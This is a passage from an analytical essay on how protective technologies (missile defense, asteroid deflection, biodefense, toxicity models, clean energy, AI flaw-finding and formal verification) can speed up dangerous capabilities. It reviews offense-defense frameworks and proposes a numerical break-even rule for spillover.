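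The United States is now trying again with Golden Dome, a program that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend against missiles from any adversary. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that no effective defense against long-range missiles is in prospect, and that even an ineffective one is dangerous because rivals will respond to what they think it might become by adding warheads and developing weapons that can evade or attack it. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) also warns of an arms race without the promised protection. Russia had already developed new delivery systems after the United States left the treaty that had limited missile defenses, and Vladimir Putin presented them in 2018 as a direct response.

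The rival does the dangerous work itself in response to the protective work, so this can happen without any knowledge leaking. The closest parallel in AI is competitors' increased spending after ChatGPT's release.

The size of the effect is hard to establish. Putin had political reasons to blame Washington, and Russia might have built some of the weapons anyway. What a shield covers also matters. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will focus on attacks by small hostile states and surprise attacks on US leaders. Protecting the people who would order a retaliation makes a first strike on the United States less tempting, the opposite of what the critics fear.

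But rivals cannot be sure that the program will stop there. A second stage, due by 2035, is to use more advanced technology, and 12 contractors have already passed ground tests for space-based interceptors. The general in charge expects to spend $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. If Lamb and Grego are right, Russia and China will plan for the larger system.

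### Could the means to divert an asteroid also aim one?

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the chance that an asteroid would disrupt civilization in the next century at one in a few thousand. They opposed developing a defense in advance, arguing that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto a collision course. The second task is harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

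Even the telescope survey they supported would add to this danger. About 100 large asteroids were then known to cross the Earth's orbit, and only about one of them a century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it at the Earth. Astronomers thought about 2,000 existed, so a complete list would give an attacker about 20 opportunities a century.

At one point, Sagan and Ostro give odds of 5,000 to 1 against finding a threatening asteroid in the 21st century. At those odds, a perfect deflection system would do more harm than good if it created a greater than 1-in-5,000 chance per century of an equally bad impact through malice or accident. They thought the real chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than that of a natural impact.

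Sagan and Ostro recommended surveying for asteroids first and developing deflection only if the survey found a threat. Waiting would do little harm, because a survey would probably reveal a threatening asteroid decades before impact. The advice is weaker for comets, since those from the outer solar system may give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro considered a defense against them unaffordable anyway.

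Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a report for donors, replies that aiming an asteroid is much harder than deflecting one. A defender can push it anywhere except toward the Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target, and the defender may then be able to deflect it. Asteroids also make poor weapons because they are slow, hard to hide and indiscriminate. Sagan and Ostro had pointed out that some rulers, such as Hitler in 1945, were willing to destroy even their own people. Founders Pledge accepts that such people exist but expects them to choose a cheaper weapon.

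This reply makes deflection look defense-dominant, at least until people settle other planets. But it does not fully answer the argument, because a natural impact is so unlikely that even a very small chance of misuse could be the greater risk.

The risk of misuse probably also depends on how the asteroid is deflected. Sagan and Ostro mostly discussed nuclear explosions, but an article in Scientific American argues that crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid would be enough in the vast majority of cases. NASA tested this method successfully in 2022, without waiting for a threat. Sagan and Ostro said their objection applied to every method, but a weaker push should let an attacker redirect fewer asteroids. Nobody is known to have tried to misuse the technology.

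### Biodefense

Biodefense researchers study dangerous microbes to find ways to detect, prevent and treat the diseases those microbes cause. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and material from a program meant to protect against such attacks.

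The US government responded by paying for much more biodefense research, which gave more people access to dangerous microbes. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing the microbes in any year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of an attack is about 1% a year, and with 10,000 it is about 10%. The extra research may still be worthwhile, especially if it produces vaccines that also work against natural outbreaks, but its benefits have to outweigh the added risk.

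Ten years later, a dispute began over two experiments with bird flu. The virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States modified bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should watch for.

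A US advisory board asked the two teams to leave key details out of their papers because others could use them to make a dangerous virus. Many influenza researchers paused similar work. The board later approved revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. The government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017 under new review rules.

In this case the danger spreads through published knowledge, which nobody can take back. No one is known to have used the papers to cause harm, and scientists still disagree about how much the experiments helped with monitoring or vaccines.

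Sandberg thinks the risk in such work is obvious beforehand, because the experiment is meant to make a pathogen spread more easily. He would put more effort into vaccines against whole classes of pathogens, which researchers can develop without making any pathogen more dangerous. He makes a similar point about vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals. Some proposals use a virus as the carrier, which could be misused or get out of control. A non-viral carrier might protect the animals with less risk. Biologists can therefore sometimes get most of the benefit without the dangerous part.

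### A drug-safety model in reverse

A 2022 experiment left much less room for that. Drug researchers use AI to propose new molecules and a second program to predict how toxic each one would be. Normally the system lowers the scores of molecules it predicts to be toxic. One team reversed this, so predicted toxicity raised the score.

According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, the system produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The team made none of them, withheld operational details, and published the result as a warning. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the warning as a "wake-up call" for the industry.

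The toxicity predictor is dual use. It is meant to keep harmful drugs away from patients, but the more accurate it is, the more it also helps people who want to find poisons. Developers can't build one that is useful only to people who want to avoid poisons. They can only limit who uses the system or which data they include.

The practical danger may be small. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) says that computational chemists already knew such models could be reversed. He also says that predicting a molecule's toxicity does not show whether it can be manufactured at reasonable cost, and that attackers have little need for new poisons because existing ones are so lethal. He considers the chance of a real threat very low and worries more that alarm will lead to rules that obstruct useful research.

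His argument is convincing about the experiment, which showed that the system is easy to redirect but did not test whether its molecules are toxic. It is less reassuring about later systems, because it depends partly on what 2022 models could not predict.

### Clean energy and its rival

Clean energy is the usual example of differential technological development that worked. Governments and companies supported solar power when it was far too expensive to compete, at first largely because they worried that fossil fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, which means ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%.

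Patent citations give a rough measure of knowledge spillovers, because inventors who apply for a patent have to cite the earlier patents their invention builds on. *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen, 2013) analyzes about three million citations to more than a million inventions in energy production, cars, fuel and lighting. It reports that clean inventions, such as electric cars, received 43% more citations than dirty ones, such as combustion engines, from the same field, year and patent office.

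The true difference in their model is slightly larger. The model has the form

expected citations = exp(β × clean + other factors),

where "clean" is 1 for a clean invention and 0 for a dirty one. The estimate of β is 0.426, which the paper reads as 43%. But exp(0.426) is about 1.53, so clean inventions received 53% more citations. For lighting, β is 1.596, which means almost five times as many.

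Citations are an imperfect measure of learning. In a 2017 draft of the study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a survey in which inventors were fully aware of fewer than a third of the patents their own patents cited. Patent examiners add many of the citations, though leaving these out barely changed the overall result. Clean technology probably has an advantage in citations because it is new, since inventions in robotics and nanotechnology, which are also new, were cited even more.

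Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also use "spillover" differently, to mean knowledge that helps any later inventor, and they treat it as a benefit that justifies larger subsidies. Capability spillover would be only the part that helps dirty technology, for example if research on wind turbines improved oil drilling.

Jee and Srivastav (2024) found in *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies* that fewer than a tenth of clean US patents directly cite a dirty one. Nearly two-thirds have an indirect link, often through shared technology such as control systems or heat management. These citations show how much clean technology drew on dirty technology, whereas harmful spillover would go from clean to dirty. Still, two fields with so few direct links probably don't advance each other much.

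There are exceptions. Oil companies' experience of building at sea helped create offshore wind power, and the Norwegian oil company Equinor planned to use clean technology to support fossil fuel production, with a wind farm supplying electricity to five oil and gas platforms.

Clean and dirty technologies also compete for customers. A power company that buys a solar farm needs less coal, so sales of one reduce the money available to improve the other. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen's *Knowledge spillovers from clean technologies* lists four studies in which environmental policies moved innovation from dirty to clean technology.

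Even so, fossil fuel technology kept advancing. Clean technology's share of US patents peaked in 2010 and then fell. Jee and Srivastav link the decline partly to hydraulic fracturing, a way of extracting oil and gas that made natural gas very cheap.

### Is protective AI a substitute for dangerous AI?

Jee and Srivastav describe an influential economic model in which each clean or dirty invention builds only on earlier ones in its own field. Suppose both technologies start at a quality of 100, and research improves the favored one by 10% a year. Without spillover, the favored technology reaches 259 after ten years and its rival stays at 100. If a tenth of the yearly percentage gain carries over, the rival improves by 1% a year and reaches 110. If four-fifths carries over, the rival improves by 8% a year and reaches 216, so favoring one technology has achieved little.

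Protective and dangerous AI share much more than solar panels and coal plants do. A model that verifies software and one that helps with AI research can start from the same base model, be trained with the same methods and run on the same chips. The training experiments do not show what share of a gain carries over, but they give no reason to assume the share is as small as it is in energy.

Protective AI and other AI products usually do not compete for customers either. A bank that buys AI to check its code will not stop buying AI to write code, and may buy more because checking has become easier. Many protective AI projects are therefore more like an efficient gasoline engine than an electric car. An efficient engine burns less fuel per mile, but it also makes gasoline cars more attractive to buyers. Similarly, reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots both safer and easier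 to sell.

Some protective AI replaces something more dangerous. A hospital could use a model without knowledge of dangerous viruses instead of one that has it, and a company can replace vulnerable software with a verified version. Protective and dangerous projects also compete for scarce chips, so a month of training on proofs may displace a month of training on AI research. This competition is weaker than competition in energy, because a successful protective product brings in money for more chips.

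### Could people have foreseen the effects?

People warned of most of these dangers early. Founders Pledge traces the idea of asteroid weapons to a 1964 book, almost six decades before NASA's test. Analysts objected to Reagan's shield when it was only a proposal. The advisory board discussed the influenza experiments before publication, though only after the researchers had done them.

The specialists closest to a technology did not always warn of its dangers. Sagan and Ostro complained that Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had held a three-day workshop on intercepting asteroids without one clear statement that the technology might be dangerous. They noted that deflection appealed to parts of the defense establishment when budgets were shrinking.

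Sandberg argues that harm is easiest to foresee when it follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. Even then, experts can miss important uses. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in his work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

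Foreseeing that a technology could do harm is also easier than agreeing on whether it makes the world safer overall. Besides missile shields, Nielsen gives several examples of technologies on which well-informed people disagree:

- Nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back threaten another country with destruction, but their purpose is to deter it from attacking. Which side prevails may depend on the owner's military doctrine and institutions.
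- Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, might limit global warming. It might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, and Bostrom warns against forms that one person could use alone.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or let companies and governments influence them.
- Vaccines protect people, but an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen still considers them protective on balance.

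Nielsen draws on conversations, not a survey, so he cannot say how common such disagreement is. But if thoughtful people are equally sure of opposite answers, one expert's confidence is weak evidence. He recommends repeated assessments by independent people and suggests that prediction markets might help. He considers some cases clear, such as flame-resistant building materials and safer aircraft.

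### Famous failures and forgotten successes

These cases are well known because something went wrong or because someone warned that it might. Few people write about protective technologies that worked and had no side effects, so the cases can show that side effects are possible but not how often they occur.

Suppose that 10 out of 200 protective projects caused serious spillover. If historians remember eight of those ten and only two of the other 190, then 80% of the remembered projects caused serious spillover, although the true rate is 5%. The actual harm in the cases here has also been limited. The anthrax letters killed people, and missile defense probably contributed to an arms race, but asteroid deflection, the influenza papers and the toxic-molecule experiment have caused no known deaths.

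The record can also understate the harm from protective work. People may never notice that a protective project helped a dangerous one, especially if the dangerous one is secret. The influenza papers and the toxic-molecule experiment are recent, and someone could still misuse their findings.

The patent studies largely avoid this problem because they include every patented invention in the fields they cover, whether or not anyone remembers it. Nielsen calls for more thorough historical surveys of which technologies had surprising consequences. A survey could trace what came of every protective project that one government agency funded in a given year, such as 1990, including projects that nobody has written about since.

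## How can one tell whether a capability favors defense?

Because well-informed people disagree about whether technologies such as missile shields make the world safer, several writers have proposed more systematic tests. Some concern the capability itself, such as whether defenders could ever close every gap, and others concern who gets to use it. Formal verification does well on nearly all the tests. Finding security flaws and forecasting both get mixed results, partly because the tests conflict on whether powerful tools should be shared widely. None of the tests covers whether building the capability would also speed up AI research.

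### Can outsiders tell protection from attack?

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when a country can make itself safer without threatening its neighbors. He thought the answer depended on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can distinguish forces meant for one from forces meant for the other. He measured advantage partly by whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each additional dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call the article foundational in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

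His two questions produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell the two apart | Most dangerous, since even peaceful countries have to arm like aggressors | Tense, but all countries can be fairly safe |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Aggression is possible, but preparations for it give a warning | Safest |

A fortress is clearly defensive because it cannot advance into a neighbor's territory. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range. In 1973 Egypt used them to cover its troops as the troops attacked Israeli forces.

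Proving that a program cannot crash favors defense, but searching for flaws can serve either defense or attack. A company that scans a popular open-source library for flaws may plan to report them or to use them in an attack. Outsiders cannot tell which until a report arrives or fails to arrive.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful technology apart for long. In a 1955 essay, he wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and he expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade. Clancy (2024), who quotes the essay in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, answers that keeping them apart for even several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

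Jervis's table suggests that any shift toward defense is an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes this with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, as in Jervis's account, states are best off when defense has a large advantage. However, they are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and any wars they fight are also large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A small improvement in defense could therefore leave states worse off if attack previously had a very large advantage. This is less of a concern in computer security, because most criminals do not weigh the cost of arming against the risk of being attacked.

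### Does more investment eventually favor defense?

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the balance between offense and defense can change when both sides invest more, even if neither invents anything new. This matters for AI because it often lets attackers and defenders do much more of what they already do.

One of their models describes an army defending a border with ten points where the enemy might attack. At most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each point, and attackers need to outnumber defenders by two to one to break through. The defenders do not know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. The attackers concentrate on as few points as possible. At each point they attack, the force that breaks through is

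attacking force − 2 × defending force,

or zero if this is negative. If each side has two units, for instance, the defenders have 0.2 units at every point and the attackers have one unit at each of two points. The force that breaks through is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 units.

| Units on each side | Units that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

As both armies grow, attackers benefit first, because they can exploit gaps in the line, and defenders benefit later, once they have enough troops to cover all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling". Their example is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German invasion exploited this gap. If both countries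 had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

Software flaws follow the same pattern in their model. As both sides get better at searching, attackers first have more usable flaws and then fewer, as in the earlier calculation with 100 flaws.

The pattern depends on four conditions. Fully protecting a point must make it safe, and the defender must eventually be able to protect every point fully. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. An attack that fails at every point must also fail as a whole.

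Missile defense probably does not meet the condition that defenders can protect every point. Suppose the defender has one interceptor for each of the attacker's missiles, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target. On average, two missiles out of 10 get through, 20 out of 100 and 200 out of 1,000, so the damage keeps growing as both sides invest. A defender with unlimited interceptors could in theory surround a ship with a wall of them, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

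Software may not meet this condition either. In the model, no new flaws appear, but developers add some with almost every update. If they add 20 a month and defenders find nine-tenths of all existing flaws each month, about two will remain after every search, however long the defenders continue. AI-written code could increase the number of new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this limit and expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

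It also matters whether both sides find the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders have found, which would make defensive searches nearly useless at low levels of investment. A 2017 RAND Corporation study supported his argument but did not settle the question. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. The PHP flaws of 2026 are a single case that fits their suggestion, since two organizations independently reported the same cause on the same day.

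Formal verification can reach full coverage more directly, within the limits of the specification, because nobody has to find the flaws one by one. But engineers have to redo at least some of the work when the program changes.

### Does it protect people without concentrating power?

A technology may favor defense and still be dangerous because it gives power to whoever runs the defense. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, therefore wants protective technology that does not require people to hand more power to central authorities. He wants it to keep people safe even if the people or AI systems in charge turn out to be bad.

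He thinks that defense and decentralization support each other. Free societies do best when defense is easy, because people who cannot protect themselves will either fight constantly or end up under the rule of the strongest. To explain why he wants both, along with fast progress, he describes what happens when one is missing:

- If builders spread power but neglect defense, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently.
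- If they build defenses and leave control at the center, the center may itself cause the disaster or handle it badly. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air.
- If they try to slow technology down, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly continues gets ahead.

The technologies he favors include air filters, cheap virus detectors, open-source vaccines that ordinary medical facilities could make, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. A tracking device that everyone had to wear might prevent terrorism, but it would fail his test.

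Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to satisfy both halves of the test. A public release would have spread the model's power more evenly, but attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders.

Buterin himself accepts some central control in an emergency. Critics had told him that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before defenses are ready. He answers that he would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. To limit their power, each approval would apply to all such chips or none, and at least one of the bodies would have to have no military ties, but the three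 would still control most of the world's AI.

### Who can use it, and who gets the protection?

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, consider most AI technology neutral in itself. They argue that its effect depends on how people develop, distribute and control it, and that the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. Their framework has six parts:

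- Raw capability covers the range of subjects a system can handle and how good it is at each.
- Access covers who can use the system, at what price, and how much control they have over it.
- Adaptability is how easily people can retrain the system or transfer its skills to another model.
- Release and spread concern how the developer distributes the system and how easily it fits into other products.
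- Safeguards include refusals, filters, monitoring and audits.
- Context includes regulation and tensions between countries.

The framework has been applied to disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that would fool a doctor, but it can also detect subtle errors in such advice. If the model is easy to retrain, attackers can remove its filters and defenders can update it to recognize new tricks.

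As this example suggests, several parts of the framework can count for either side, and Corsi and colleagues give no rule for adding them up. They say that future work should find measurable indicators for each part. For now, people can use the framework to list what to consider, but not to determine which side a capability favors. It does highlight choices that developers can change. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 performed about equally well on three simulated networks, but anyone can download Kimi's weights and retrain the model, so its safeguards offer much less protection.

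Corsi and colleagues also think that attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. A related argument about the "dual-use gap" appeared in 2026 in online discussions of AI-assisted attacks. As models improve, they become more useful to both defenders and attackers, but the added benefits and harms do not cancel out. Large companies can afford the best models and the staff to use them, while a three-person company, a school or a volunteer who maintains a small program often cannot.

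An advance that helps attackers and defenders equally can still harm defenders who don't have it, which challenges Bostrom's rule that such an advance is neutral. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and businesses need 20 days to install it. If AI makes both ten times faster, attackers need three days and businesses two, so businesses that use AI are still safe. But a business without AI, which was safe before, still needs 20 days and is now exposed for 17.

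The test for any protective capability is therefore whether weak targets will get the protection, which does not always require them to use the capability themselves. If a large company pays to verify a compression library, every small business that installs the new version benefits. A defense can therefore pass the test even if only rich organizations can operate it. The test is most useful for defenses that each user has to buy, configure or install, because many users will not do so, as slow patching has already shown.

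### What happens when small groups get the newest tools?

Clancy, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about unequal access. He asks whether speeding up science is still worthwhile if it also brings new biological weapons sooner. As part of his answer, he models who gets new technology first.

Developing new technology usually takes a lot of money and many specialists. At its peak, the atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand American workers, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons. Most people do not want to cause mass death, so groups that want to tend to be small and have trouble recruiting experts. Defenders can hire openly and raise money. In 2020, about one in every 20 to 25 scientific papers was about COVID-19, and companies with thousands of employees produced the new vaccines.

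In the model, science increases the number of available capabilities by a proportion g each year. Large organizations can use new capabilities at once, while small groups have to wait T years. A share s of the capabilities are safe and a share o are offensive. If A is the number at the start, then after t years large organizations have A × (1 + g)^t and small groups have A × (1 + g)^(t − T). Clancy assumes that only small groups attack, so

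safe capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T.

Suppose s and o are equal and the wait is 20 years, which is also Clancy's estimate of the usual historical gap between a scientific discovery and the technology based on it. If science grows by 2% a year, defenders have 1.49 safe capabilities for every offensive one available to attackers. At 4%, they have 2.19. Faster science speeds up both kinds of technology, but it also puts defenders further ahead because attackers are always 20 years behind.

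AI could shrink this lead by helping small groups do work that used to require a large team. Clancy supposes that it gives them a share x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes

(s / o) / ((1 − x) / (1 + g)^T + x).

(The simplified formula in Clancy's appendix ends in 1 instead of x, which does not follow from his definitions.)

| Share x that AI gives to small groups | Ratio if science grows 2% a year | Ratio if science grows 4% a year |
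|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| 25% | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Faster science still helps whenever x is below 100%, but it helps less and less. If x is 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 2 however fast science advances. Keeping the newest tools away from small groups may then improve safety more than speeding up research would.

The result also depends on the wait staying the same length. If doubling the growth rate from 2% to 4% halves the wait from 20 years to 10, the ratio is 1.48, almost the same as before. In AI the wait may be short. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. It also notes that cheaper training lets the biggest spenders build better models, so they can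 stay ahead while older capabilities spread. A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately removes the cost barrier for that model.

The model also counts capabilities without weighting them by how much damage each can do, though one new pathogen could matter more than a hundred defensive inventions. It leaves out large attackers as well. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks worked at a government laboratory, and states break into computers too.

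A capability that favors defense may still not be worth developing if it brings a danger forward. Clancy estimates that a program that advanced science by a year would need to cut the annual risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by about 2% to make up for bringing that risk forward, whereas he estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by about 0.26%. He was surprised to find that allowing for science's ability to reduce the risks made little difference to his overall results, and he moved the argument to an appendix.

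### Three capabilities compared

The table applies the tests to finding software flaws, formal verification and forecasting. The entries are rough judgments.

| Test | Finding flaws | Formal verification | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders tell protection from attack? | No | Mostly | No |
| Which side has the advantage? | Depends on how fast users install fixes | Defense | Depends on the use |
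| Can defenders eventually cover every gap? | Perhaps, if they outpace new flaws | Yes, within the specification | No |
| Does it avoid concentrating power? | Not while a company restricts access | Yes, since anyone can check a proof | Yes if forecasts are public, no if one group keeps them |
| What does the six-part checklist suggest? | Strongly affected by access and safeguards | Little harm even with open release | Strongly affected by access and context |
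| Do weak targets get protection? | Only if they install the fixes | Yes, if they use verified software | Only if someone acts on the forecasts |
| Does it help if large organizations are ahead? | Yes, while the lead lasts | Somewhat, but the protection does not depend on it | Yes if they are well-intentioned |

Formal verification does best because it can remove an opportunity for attack without creating a comparable new one.

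Forecasting is harder to judge. Public forecasts of a pandemic would help hospitals prepare, and Buterin considers prediction markets valuable even in hostile settings. But a government planning an invasion could also use forecasts to choose when its neighbor's allies are least likely to respond. Defenders have no fixed list of future events to cover, so the idea of filling every gap does not really apply. Forecasts can also make two hostile countries safer by helping them reach a treaty, a benefit that is easy to miss with tests built around attackers and defenders.

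The tests give the most conflicting results for the ability to find software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that this ability favors defense in the long run, if the tools become good enough. The dual-use gap argument concerns the years before then, and computers that may remain unpatched afterward. Both could be right, since well-maintained software can fare very differently from neglected software.

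These approaches also conflict on who should have access to the best flaw-finding tools. In Clancy's model, restricting them to large defenders lowers x and improves the ratio. Under Buterin's test, the same restriction is a concentration of power, and according to the dual-use gap argument, it also leaves small organizations without tools of their own. Giving everyone access solves those two problems but removes the defenders' lead.

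A developer can partly avoid the conflict by sharing the protection instead of the tool. A company could keep a powerful flaw-finding model private, run it on widely used software and publish the fixes. Small organizations would then not have to buy or operate the model, though the company would still hold the power that worries Buterin, and the published fixes would still give attackers clues. The conflict hardly arises for formal verification, because there is little reason to restrict access to it.

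### One field at a time

These tests consider each field separately, but a society needs protection in many fields at once. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defense can be strong enough in all of them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants countries to build the ability to halt dangerous AI development together. They argue that if advanced AI spreads widely, some of it will reach terrorists who do not fear retaliation, so defenders will have to be able to block every weapon of mass destruction. They call this "a very strong requirement" and expect biological weapons in particular to be much easier to use than to stop.

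How much this matters depends on how the risk is spread across fields. Suppose ten fields each have an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is about 40%, and perfect defenses in nine fields would cut it to 5%. But if biology has a 30% chance and the other nine fields have 1% each, perfect defenses everywhere except biology would reduce the total only from 36% to 30%. Attackers might also switch to the undefended field, which would reduce the benefit in either case.

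Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers that spend the most on computing will probably discover dangerous capabilities first and can use the time before others catch up to build defenses. They add, however, that biotechnology may greatly favor attackers, even when defenders have better models.

Another reply is that defenders adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* uses the example of accurate long-range rifles, which gave assassins a huge advantage compared with 19th-century guns. The Secret Service can change its methods too, so this advantage alone is not a good reason to predict many more assassinations of US presidents. But stable death rates would not show that the balance had stayed the same, an objection that *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes to a similar argument based on deaths in conflict. A president who gives up open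 cars and walks in public may be as safe as before, but the new weapon has still made protection more burdensome. Adaptation also takes time, and a society might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic.

Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology may avoid some risks. They add that strong controls on the supply of dangerous technology could make the strategy more workable, though governments would have to be much more involved. A few months earlier, Buterin had proposed combining defense with liability and a possible pause. The objection is therefore convincing against relying on defense alone, but a partial defense combined with controls on dangerous materials could still prevent many attacks.

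The other problem with judging one field at a time is spillover. The table's seven rows compare only attackers and defenders who use the finished capability, so all seven could favor a capability whose development also produces a better AI researcher. Training a model for formal verification carries this risk, even though formal verification does best in the table.

Jervis's question about telling protection from attack comes closest to covering this problem when applied to developers. *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* treats AI capabilities as offense and AI safety as defense. It places the world in the most dangerous corner of Jervis's table, where organizations gain an advantage by investing in capabilities and outsiders cannot tell which kind of work they are doing. One possible reason is that both kinds use very similar methods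 and experiments. The post calls its analogy weak, but it identifies a real difficulty with protective training. A company that trains a model on a million proofs may want safer software, a better coding agent or both, and the training would look much the same from outside. Even knowing the company's intentions would not show whether the training favors defense, because those intentions do not determine what else the model learns.

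## When does spillover outweigh the benefit?

A protective project can speed up something dangerous and still be worth doing. For most safety research, the harm from spillover is probably small compared with the benefit. Spillover is more likely to outweigh the benefit when a project develops a dangerous capability that nobody else was about to develop, or when it uses up time that adding researchers cannot make up for.

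### A break-even rule

One can compare the two effects by measuring both in months. Let B be the number of months by which a project brings protective work forward, and S the number of months of dangerous progress it causes. The redundancy, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the share of S that would have happened just as soon without the project. C is the harm of getting the danger one month sooner, divided by the good of getting the protection one month sooner. The project does more good than harm if

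B > (1 − ρ) × S × C.

Suppose a company trains a model to verify software. The work brings protection forward by 6 months and AI research ability by 1.2 months, and C is 10. If none of the spillover is redundant, the harm is 1.2 × 10 = 12 months of protective progress, twice the benefit. If half of it is redundant, the harm is 6 months and the project breaks even. The project is worthwhile only if more than half of the spillover is redundant (ρ > 0.5).

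These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real project. The break-even redundancy is 1 − B / (S × C). The table shows how it changes when one number varies and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Redundancy needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None (B = 6, S = 1.2, C = 10) | 50% |
| B = 3 | 75% |
| B = 12 | 0% |
| S = 0.3 | None, since the harm is at most 3 months |
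| S = 2.4 | 75% |
| C = 2 | None, since the harm is at most 2.4 months |
| C = 100 | 95% |

The benefit can be redundant too. Suppose that 80% of the protective gain and 80% of the spillover would have come just as soon without the project. The project then adds 1.2 months of protection and does harm worth 2.4 months, so the harm is still twice the benefit.

Using average values for S and C also understates the expected harm if the two tend to be high together. Suppose S is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2.2 months, and C is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The averages are still 1.2 and 10, but if the high values occur together, the average harm before redundancy is (0.2 × 2 + 2.2 × 18) / 2 = 20 months, and the break-even redundancy rises to 70%. The high values may well occur together, because if AI research depends mainly on code and reasoning rather than scarce chips, training on proofs will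 advance it more, and the resulting progress will also leave less time for everything else.

A project can pass the test and still be worse than an alternative. With a redundancy of 70%, the verification project has a net benefit of 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 months. A smaller project that brings protection forward by 3 months and AI research ability by 0.1 would have a net benefit of 2.7 months.

### Why would a month of danger cost so much?

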